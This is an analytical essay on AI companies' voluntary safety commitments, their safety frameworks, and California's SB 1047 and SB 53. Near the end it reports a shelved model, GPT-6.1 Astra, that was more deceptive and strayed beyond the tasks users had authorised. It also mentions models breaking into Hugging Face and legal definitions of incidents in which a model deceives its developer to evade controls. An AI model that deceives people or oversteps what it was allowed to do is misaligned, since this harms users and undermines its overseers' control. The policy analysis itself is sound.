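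All 16 companies also earned a point for joining a forum, because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had a good public record on the promises that a regulator would care about most. They were the only two to earn the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that let the institute test their models, and the only two that showed they had red-teamed for every risk on the list.

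### Undisclosed or not done?

A zero in this study can mean that a company broke its promise, or that it kept the promise but published nothing about it. This ambiguity matters most for model weights, because describing their defences in detail would help a thief. But Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each disclosed enough to earn two of the three points, and each criterion was met by at least one company. A company can evidently say that it restricts access to its weights without explaining how.

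Secrecy is a weaker excuse for the low scores on red-teaming. Under that commitment in the July text, companies promise to disclose their testing and safety procedures in their public reports, so a company that tested a model within scope and published nothing broke part of its promise. Wang and colleagues, however, write that only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. It is also hard to know which models were in scope. Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship whether or not it was more powerful than the frontier of July 2023, and some July signatories may have had no model that was.

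In *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players* (Miller, 2024), all seven original signatories described what they were doing, though Inflection gave only a general statement. All said that they tested their models internally and externally before release, but Wang and colleagues, working from documents of about the same date, found too little evidence to credit Amazon or Microsoft with external red-teaming. The companies also told Miller that they were taking extra measures against insider threats, but in their discussion Wang and colleagues credit only Anthropic with disclosing such a programme.

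So the scores probably understate what the companies did. Outsiders can't tell by how much, because a company's answer to a journalist is no better verified than the claims on its website. Miller noticed that none of the companies used the word "audit".

Some scores may be too generous because Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even when the company also undermined it. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

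The study also can't show that the commitments changed companies' behaviour, because it has no scores for the signatories before 2023 and, unlike King and Lenox's study of Responsible Care, no comparison group of companies that stayed out. The July signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's business practices were a better fit for the commitments. If so, the gap reflects existing differences between the groups more than any effect of signing.

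### The executive order

The White House had announced in July that an executive order would follow, and Biden signed it on 30 October 2023. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) reported that it placed requirements on the industry as well as on federal agencies. The order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to give the government their red-teaming results and describe how they protected the model weights.

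The companies had promised to do both kinds of work three months earlier, so this is a fairly clear case of the template effect. The order also fixed some defects in the promises. It used a numerical threshold instead of the July text's ambiguous term "frontier", and it gave the government a right to the information. But it did not set a safety standard that models had to meet or give officials the power to stop a release.

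A president can create such a duty without Congress, and the next president can remove it the same way. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, when it was less than 15 months old. Wang and colleagues point out that the revocation, which ended the binding rule, did not undo the voluntary commitments. However, the administration that had promised to "remind these companies of their responsibilities" had left office.

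### Did the promises help or delay a law?

The Biden administration also wanted legislation. In the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Biden called the commitments "a promising step" and said that managing the risks would take new laws, regulations and oversight. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, said he would build on the pledges. In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), published by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, the center's Paul Scharre welcomed the pledges on the condition that they led to binding regulation.

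Axios was more suspicious, arguing that the commitments fell well short of several bills that members of Congress had just drafted and that opponents could use them as a reason to delay anything tougher. The report in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser described the companies' purpose as partly to "forestall, or shape" legislation.

Congress did not pass a law specifically regulating AI in the following year, but it might well have failed to even without the companies' promises. In 2022, before there were any such promises, it failed to pass a privacy law because Republicans insisted on overriding California's privacy law and some Democrats objected. If an AI law had little chance in 2023, the promises did little to prevent one. Asking for promises again did not bring the White House any closer to a statute either. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber,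 Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that companies signed another voluntary accord in September 2026, which left any move to put it into law for later.

Company leaders publicly supported regulation, which does not fit a simple attempt to forestall it either. On the day of the announcement, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, backed a licensing regime for highly capable models. In November 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that mandatory safety testing would be necessary within a year or so. Such statements carry little risk while Congress is unlikely to act, and O'Brien and Miller reported that some smaller competitors feared costly regulation would favour OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. David Evan Harris, a former Meta employee who helped California legislators draft AI bills, said that the industry worked privately to weaken or defeat bills it disliked.

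There is better evidence that the promises shaped regulation than that they delayed it. The executive order went well beyond the companies' list on subjects such as civil rights and workers, mostly by instructing federal agencies. Its main binding duty for frontier developers was to report on the testing and security work they had already agreed to do.

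## The Seoul commitments and the companies' own safety frameworks

The White House commitments of 2023 named no test result that should stop a release. Ten months later, at a summit that Britain and South Korea hosted in Seoul, companies agreed to name such results themselves. On 21 May 2024 the two governments announced that 16 companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The list was more international than the White House's. Besides the large American developers, it included Mistral AI of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu AI of China. More companies had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

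### What the companies promised in Seoul

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in a database of AI policy documents, gives the full text. A company must set thresholds at which a severe risk "would be deemed intolerable" unless reduced. It must check how close its models are to those thresholds and explain how it will keep the risk below them. If it can't keep the risk that low, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

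The Seoul text covers any model that matches the most advanced ones, so a company can't avoid its obligations by being in second place, as it arguably could under the White House text of July 2023.

Under the Seoul commitments, the companies set the thresholds themselves, with input from their home governments only "as appropriate". According to the text, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but nobody has that job and there is no penalty for a breach. Companies may keep details secret if publishing them would increase risk or would reveal commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the benefit for society, and they decide what is proportionate. They may also change their approach if they publish their reasons.

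At Seoul, the governments of 27 countries also agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe AI risks, such as a model's ability to help someone make a biological or chemical weapon (UK government, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*). Shared thresholds would let outsiders judge each company against a public standard instead of the company's own.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), a study by the non-profit SaferAI, found frameworks from 12 companies, including ten of the original 16 signatories of the Seoul commitments. It listed six companies that had promised a framework but not produced one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of China's leading developers, had neither signed the commitments nor published a framework.

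### From a threshold to a safeguard

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, before the Seoul summit. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months (Anthropic, 2026). The governments at Seoul were therefore asking the rest of the industry to copy a practice that had started in three companies.

A framework is a set of promises that if a model reaches a certain capability, the company will have certain safeguards in place before going further. Anthropic, for example, has had to act on its threshold for chemical and biological weapons.

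A model reaches the threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it, with the potential for catastrophic damage.

Under the rules in force in 2025, Anthropic had to reassess its models after either a fourfold increase in "effective compute" or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. Effective compute combines computing power with improvements in training methods. Staff then had to make a positive case that the model was still well short of the threshold. This puts the burden of proof in the right place, since a model that nobody has tested properly can't pass by default.

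The staff sent their report to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy. These two made the decision and shared it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in Anthropic's governance.

In May 2025 Anthropic turned on the stricter safeguards as a precaution, though it had not established that a model had crossed the threshold. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing them doesn't show that a model could get a novice through the practical work of making a weapon. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

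Anthropic calls the stricter safeguards AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. One part guards against misuse by customers. In plans that Anthropic published in October 2024, this part had four layers:

1. Anthropic vets customers who need looser restrictions, such as safety testers.
2. Separate AI models, called classifiers, scan requests and answers as they happen and can block them.
3. Slower checks run afterwards, with a cheap model flagging suspicious conversations for a stronger one to examine.
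4. Staff look for new "jailbreaks", which are tricks for getting around the safeguards, and patch them quickly.

The other part protects the model's weights from theft. It included plans to require more than one person to approve access to the weights and to plant fake weights to trap intruders. To meet the standard for customers, Anthropic had to conclude that people with realistic resources were "highly unlikely" to get consistent help in causing a catastrophe.

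Anthropic made the judgement at each of these steps and could also change what the step required. On 14 May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. It argued that the biological danger comes from large numbers of people reaching an unguarded model, which a jailbreak is more likely to cause than theft by an employee. The argument is plausible, but outsiders have no good way to tell whether Anthropic was making a sensible correction or weakening a requirement it would soon have to meet.

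Anthropic's review of its policy's first year raises the same difficulty. The company disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late, had sometimes left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, and had not designed one set of tests to show the safety margin that the policy required. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The next version of the policy extended the testing interval from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting the lapses, because nobody outside the company could have found out about them.

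### Twelve frameworks graded

Stelling and colleagues graded all 12 frameworks to find out what they commit companies to do, and published the grades in December 2025. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, grouped into four equally weighted dimensions. One researcher initially scored three of the dimensions and another scored the fourth, then two more reviewed all the scores.

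Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. G42 scored 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Cohere came last with 8%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion.

| Dimension | What it covers | Median score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Finding known and new dangers | 16% | 47% |
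| Risk analysis and evaluation | Setting and measuring acceptable risk | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, advises and audits | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | | 18% | 54% |

The low scores are partly a product of the yardstick. Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a standard that no AI company had been trying to meet, and they graded only what each framework contained, so a careful company with a thin document would do badly. (They also disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third.)

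The combined score of 54% is more useful, because every practice that counts towards it already appears in some company's framework. It may still be too optimistic. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five leading developers, and a company whose models are nowhere near dangerous gives up little by promising a lot about dangerous models.

The study's most important finding is that the companies' wording is vague. They often write that they "may consider" an action such as a pause, or will take it "as appropriate". Most define thresholds with phrases like "meaningful uplift" without specifying how much uplift is meaningful. None sets a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreak attempts. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of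 billions of dollars, but it doesn't specify what probability of such harm it would accept. The threshold might mean one chance in a hundred or one in a million, so an outsider would find it hard to prove a breach. Frameworks like these don't meet the condition in the Seoul text that it should be possible to assess a breach.

Vague wording in a safety framework can reflect immature science rather than evasion. Anthropic's biological threshold is more specific than most, yet the company still couldn't tell whether its models had crossed it. At this stage, a precise number might only look rigorous.

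That excuse doesn't apply to governance, where the gap between the median and the combined best practices is largest. A company needs no new science to appoint an independent auditor or specify who can veto a release. Yet seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and all 12 scored zero on a commitment to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. OpenAI has an internal safety group that advises on releases, but the company's leaders can decide without it.

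### Promises that depend on rivals

Several companies have since made their promises conditional on what competitors do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the danger had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. The first version, from December 2023, had no such exception and allowed OpenAI to release only models whose risk it rated "medium" or lower after safeguards.

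Google DeepMind followed in September 2025 with version 3.0 of its framework, which lets it defend a release by arguing that the model adds little risk compared with what competitors already offer. Stelling and colleagues found no such provision in version 2.0. They also found that Google had removed some of its more precise language. One threshold had covered models that could substantially speed up AI research, and gave doubling the 2020–2024 pace as an example. The new version describes a substantial speedup from "historical rates" and gives no figure. The old version named three internal councils that might review a decision, while the new one refers to an "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes.

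Like OpenAI and Google, Meta and Anthropic made their safety commitments depend partly on what competitors do. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so Meta need not act on a danger that a rival's model already poses. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones.

The argument for these clauses is that holding back a model achieves little once a criminal can get the same help elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum has added that fixed thresholds could put a careful developer at a disadvantage. Both points are reasonable for a company considering its own position. It is in the same position as the safe company that loses to an unsafe one in the race model.

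When most of the leading developers have such a clause, one careless release could justify weaker safeguards at several companies, and each release with weaker safeguards would become part of the baseline for the others. Stelling and colleagues raise this possibility but do not report any company using its clause.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, revised its framework in a way that is harder to defend. In February 2025 it published a draft with specific capability thresholds. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, without the report on test results that xAI had promised in the draft. In the final framework, published in August, xAI removed the thresholds and a commitment to let outside testers attack its safeguards, and changed "would" to "may" in several places. It may have decided that the thresholds were badly chosen, but it published no explanation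 that would let anyone check.

### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic's revision of 24 February 2026 attracted far more attention, because a promise to pause had been the core of its policy. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's progress outpaced its safety procedures. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says the commitment covered both development and deployment. The clause on competitors had already qualified that commitment by May 2025.

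Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out two separate lists. The first contains the safeguards Anthropic plans to have whatever anyone else does, such as keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for the biological threshold. The second, more demanding list contains what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic writes of these measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

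Some promises to delay remain, but they depend on what competitors do. They apply to "highly capable" models, which currently means models that could bring about two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in one year.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
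- If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will delay until it matches or exceeds their safeguards.

Neither promise applies when Anthropic is level with a rival whose safeguards are weak, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Under its May 2025 policy, Anthropic would have had to pause in that situation unless it used the policy's clause on competitors to lower the required safeguards.

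Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous, so reaching one did not produce the clear public evidence it had hoped would persuade other companies and governments to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And a single company might be unable to achieve the safeguards needed for more advanced models. Anthropic cited a study by the research organisation RAND that found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

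Anthropic's underlying argument is that if careful developers pause and others don't, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research. An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark that Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeats.

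Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen", and it gave up the promise before ever having to pause under it. One can read this as honesty, since the alternatives were to keep a commitment it expected to break or to define the higher safety levels loosely enough to meet easily. But competitors were already racing in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise, and a commitment to pause is only worth something if it holds when pausing would hurt the company.

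Many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely concluded that it had broken its word, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. It is less clear whether the company also broke the Seoul commitments, and nobody has the authority to decide. The promise there not to develop or deploy a model has no exception for what rivals do, so version 3.0 is hard to reconcile with it. But the Seoul text also lets companies change their approach if they publish their reasons, and Anthropic published its reasons at length.

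Version 3.0 also added duties for Anthropic, which now promises a public report on its models' risks every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals against which it will grade itself. If a risk report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, at least one outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version and publish a verdict. Anthropic will not restrict what reviewers publish except to protect confidential information. This addresses a point on which all 12 companies had scored zero. In February, however, none of its models was capable enough to require a review. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request a review and approve the choice of reviewer. It also clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, which any company can do without a policy.

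Anthropic dropped a duty to stop, and the new duties are mostly to publish. One would expect this if competition led companies to drop their most burdensome promises first. It also resembles what legislators have asked for, since the laws that now make frameworks compulsory focus on disclosure. Under California's law, for instance, the state can fine a developer for violating its own framework, which gives developers a reason to promise less.

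### The statement against Anthropic

The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, released *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares went on sale to the public. The statement concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company." It accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public.

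*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the center also cited the loss of the pause commitment and the company's lobbying on safety bills. The signatories included safety researchers such as Max Tegmark, but also Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. The statement had more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November, according to the center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The share sale raised more than $81 billion, so the statement evidently did not deter many investors.

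The statement's signatories are right that Anthropic weakened its safety pledges, but wrong that it did so "quietly". Anthropic announced the rewrite, explained it and kept the old versions online, and Stelling and colleagues singled it out as an example of how a company can revise a framework openly. The signatories' complaint about the gap between Anthropic's image and its conduct is stronger. Anthropic can't fully answer it by pointing out that rivals promise less, because it has asked the public to hold it to a higher standard.

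A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, had defended the company by arguing that it had made real sacrifices for safety, including a four-month delay to its Mythos model and the loss of customers under Chinese state control (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). In September he had also promised outside evaluators permanent access to the company's safety practices (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), gives the underlying argument that the danger from AI depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it, rather than being a fixed probability.

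If that is right, a careful company at the frontier can do good both by making its own models safer and by getting others to copy it. There is some evidence that others do. OpenAI and Google adopted frameworks after Anthropic, and some companies adopted similar classifiers against biological misuse. But companies can also copy each other in weakening their commitments. By early 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all had policies that let them do less if a competitor did less, and Anthropic, which had the strongest reputation for safety, had given the others a detailed argument for not promising to pause.

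### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI provides the best evidence that a company's own standards can still stop a model. In September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

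OpenAI attributed the delay to its own standards, not to a regulator's order, and it was competing with Anthropic and Google at the time. This suggests that competition does not make every unenforced promise meaningless. The delay does not seem to be an isolated case. Anthropic delayed Mythos for longer, and OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that stricter requirements were slowing its releases in general.

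The decision probably hurt OpenAI less than it seems. The company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it lost weeks rather than years. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, especially for a company whose models had broken into Hugging Face two months before, so customers and safety researchers wanted the same thing. A harder test would be a model that nearly all customers would love but that could help a few of them build a weapon. When several companies faced a similar choice in 2025, they added safeguards and released the models.

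It is also unclear how much the written framework influenced OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain referred to the company's standards, but a company can hold back a model that fails an internal test without having promised to do so. OpenAI chose the tests, set the pass mark and announced the result. If it had released the model anyway, outsiders would have had to discover the problem through use or hear about it from an employee.

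## California: from the vetoed SB 1047 to SB 53

OpenAI's own managers decided to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, which would have made holding back a dangerous model a legal duty in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reported Wiener's argument that the state had to require compliance because nobody knew who would run these companies in five years or what profit pressures they would face. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but a year later he signed a narrower one, SB 53, under which each company writes its own safety rules and the state can fine it for breaking them.

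### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure.

Before training such a model, a developer would have needed the ability to shut it down fully, including every copy under the developer's control. The developer would also have had to write a "safety and security protocol". The protocol resembled the companies' own safety frameworks, but it had to be objective and detailed enough for a third party to readily tell whether the company was following it.

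Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause a critical harm, record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care to prevent the harm. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model.

SB 1047 would have required developers to have an independent auditor check their compliance every year from 2026 and to publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who might be training a covered model and be able to cut off their access.

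Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have sued over any violation and asked a court to stop it, even before anyone was hurt. If a violation caused injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation, in addition to damages.

A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could compare its protocol with those of developers of similarly powerful models. A company that weakened its protocol alone would therefore have increased its legal risk. (The comparison would have helped less if all the developers weakened theirs together.)

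### The companies' letters

Google wrote to lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported that a legislative analysis listed Google as opposing the bill unless it was amended and Meta as having "concerns".

Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote that the bill would "jeopardize open-source models" and "rely on standards that do not exist", according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body that tracks media law. Both complaints had some force, because a developer can't control an open-weight model after release, and there was no agreed test for an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

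The final bill only partly addressed the second complaint. Developers would not have had to shut down copies outside their control, and anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a model on a large enough scale would have become the responsible developer. But Meta would still have had to take reasonable care that cheaper modifications of its models did not enable a critical harm.

In July, Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener made changes, including dropping the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state office that would have issued safety guidance and accredited auditors. On 15 August, Wiener removed the division, along with the penalty of perjury for false statements to the state. In a legal note on the bill, Bustamante attributes these amendments to "industry advice".

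The amendments did not win over OpenAI. In a letter to Wiener on 21 August, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because the risks concerned national security and a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, since Kwon objected to a state regulating the models and wrote almost nothing about what the bill required.

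The letter is also unusually direct evidence of forestalling. OpenAI (2024) argued that California should leave the matter to Washington, citing the White House commitments of 2023 and Biden's executive order. OpenAI had a fair point that federal agencies know more about weapons than a state does, but the commitments were voluntary and Trump revoked the order five months later.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wrote to Newsom on the same day as Kwon's letter. He thought the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but he wasn't certain. In Anthropic's view, the main benefit was that companies would have to adopt a safety policy and be honest about it, since nothing at the time stopped them from misleading the public about their policies or test results (Anthropic, 2024). Amodei also approved of linking a company's liability to the quality of its policy.

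Anthropic still had five concerns:

- the state's influence over mandatory audits
- court orders before any harm had occurred
- customer checks by cloud companies
- the short deadline for incident reports
- whistleblower protections that it thought employees could abuse

### The veto

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

In the veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous. Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a model worked in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, so strict standards would apply to a large model's most basic functions. The governor still agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, and accepted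 that California might have to act alone.

These reasons don't explain why Newsom signed SB 53. That law has the same computing threshold, adds a revenue threshold, and also applies regardless of the setting in which a model is used. The big difference is that SB 53 requires much less of companies. In Newsom's defence, a crude threshold does less damage in a law about disclosure than in one that creates liability. But the veto message doesn't mention liability, which industry groups had attacked hardest. A coalition letter published that August by the technology trade association CCIA (2024) called the liability risks "untenable".

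### From the expert report to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of researchers to recommend how to regulate frontier models. One of its three leaders, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed SB 1047. In its final report, published in June 2025, the group recommended that companies disclose more about their risks and safeguards, and that the state collect reports of incidents. It compared AI developers to the tobacco companies, which had known that smoking caused cancer and concealed it.

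Wiener turned part of this advice into SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. The preamble to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) describes the template effect, stating that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough.

SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

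A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework. The framework has to describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the risks from models it uses only internally. The law addresses catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.

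With each new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved in them. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular confidential summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

No official approves the framework. *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, says that the bill sets no particular standards and that developers need only explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. The framework has legal force because the developer must comply with it. If a company commits to a safeguard for models past a certain threshold and then releases such a model without it, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The same maximum applies to a misleading statement about compliance, unless the company made it reasonably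 and in good faith. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The narrow definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, and stolen model weights or loss of control over a model, but these last two only if someone is hurt or killed.

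The attorney general has no inspectors inside the companies, so a case will probably depend on employees. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

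### What disappeared, and who wanted it gone

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | Outsiders must be able to check it readily | Company decides how specific it is |
| Dangerous model | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No rule on release |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to do it | No duty |
| Outside audit | Every year | No duty |
| Incident reports | 72 hours, including events that only raise the risk | 15 days, mostly after actual harm |
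| Highest penalty | 10% of training cost, then 30%, plus damages | $1 million per violation |
| Court order against a violation | Yes | Only in whistleblower cases |
| Cloud companies | Must identify large customers | No duty |
| Whistleblowers | All employees, and contractors | Employees who work on critical risks |

For the smallest company that counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

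Company pressure explains some of these losses. The committee's staff listed more than a dozen changes that legislators had made to SB 53 "to address opposition concerns". These included dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, lowering the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removing contractors from the whistleblower protections, and limiting some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. The staff listed the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opposing the bill outright, and TechNet, CCIA and the California Chamber of Commerce as opposing it unless it was amended.

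These are trade groups, and the analysis doesn't record which company wanted which cut. In 2024, Transformer found that all the major AI developers either lobbied against SB 1047 themselves or belonged to groups that did, though members don't necessarily agree with everything their group does.

Because of the veto, SB 1047's release ban, shutdown duty and broad liability did not become law. Companies had lobbied for the veto, but so had Nancy Pelosi and other Democrats in Congress, and nobody outside the governor's office knows what influenced the decision most.

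### Why Anthropic endorsed it and OpenAI did not

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. It said it would have preferred a federal law, but AI would advance before Washington agreed on one. It also argued that without a common duty to disclose, competition would tempt developers to cut back their safety programmes. That is a sensible reason for a company in a race to want a law, and Anthropic later gave up its own promise to pause under similar pressure.

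The bill also suited Anthropic. Legislators had removed or softened all five things that worried it about SB 1047. But they had also left out something it wanted, which was incentives for safety plans to actually work. Amodei called these essential in the 2024 letter and warned that with transparency alone, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and risk only public disapproval. SB 53 comes close to transparency alone, because its fine for breaking a safety plan gives companies no incentive to write a good one.

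OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August 2025 asking California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Legislators granted a small part of this request. The Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with an equally strict federal rule in place of the state's rules on incident reports, but not in place of the framework requirement. Meta's requests are less well documented. It lobbied against the bill, then called the law a positive step after Newsom signed it.

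On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic on X of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was damaging startups. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered a week later that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue and that Anthropic had supported this exemption. He added that Anthropic had no reason to harm startups because they were among its most important customers.

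Amodei had the stronger argument in this exchange. Startups have few duties under SB 53 even if they train a frontier model, and none if they don't. Anthropic also did not start the campaign for the bill, which three advocacy groups sponsored, and its main contribution to SB 1047 was to weaken it. It is harder to dismiss the milder charge that SB 53 gives Anthropic an advantage over some large rivals. The law makes compulsory a kind of document that Anthropic was the first to publish, so complying costs Anthropic less than it costs a large rival whose policy lacks detail. But the clearest sign of capture in California is that legislators made a series of cuts to the bill for its opponents.

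### The first year

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, weeks after the law took effect, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken it by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, and its framework requires special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project found no sign that OpenAI had put these safeguards in place.

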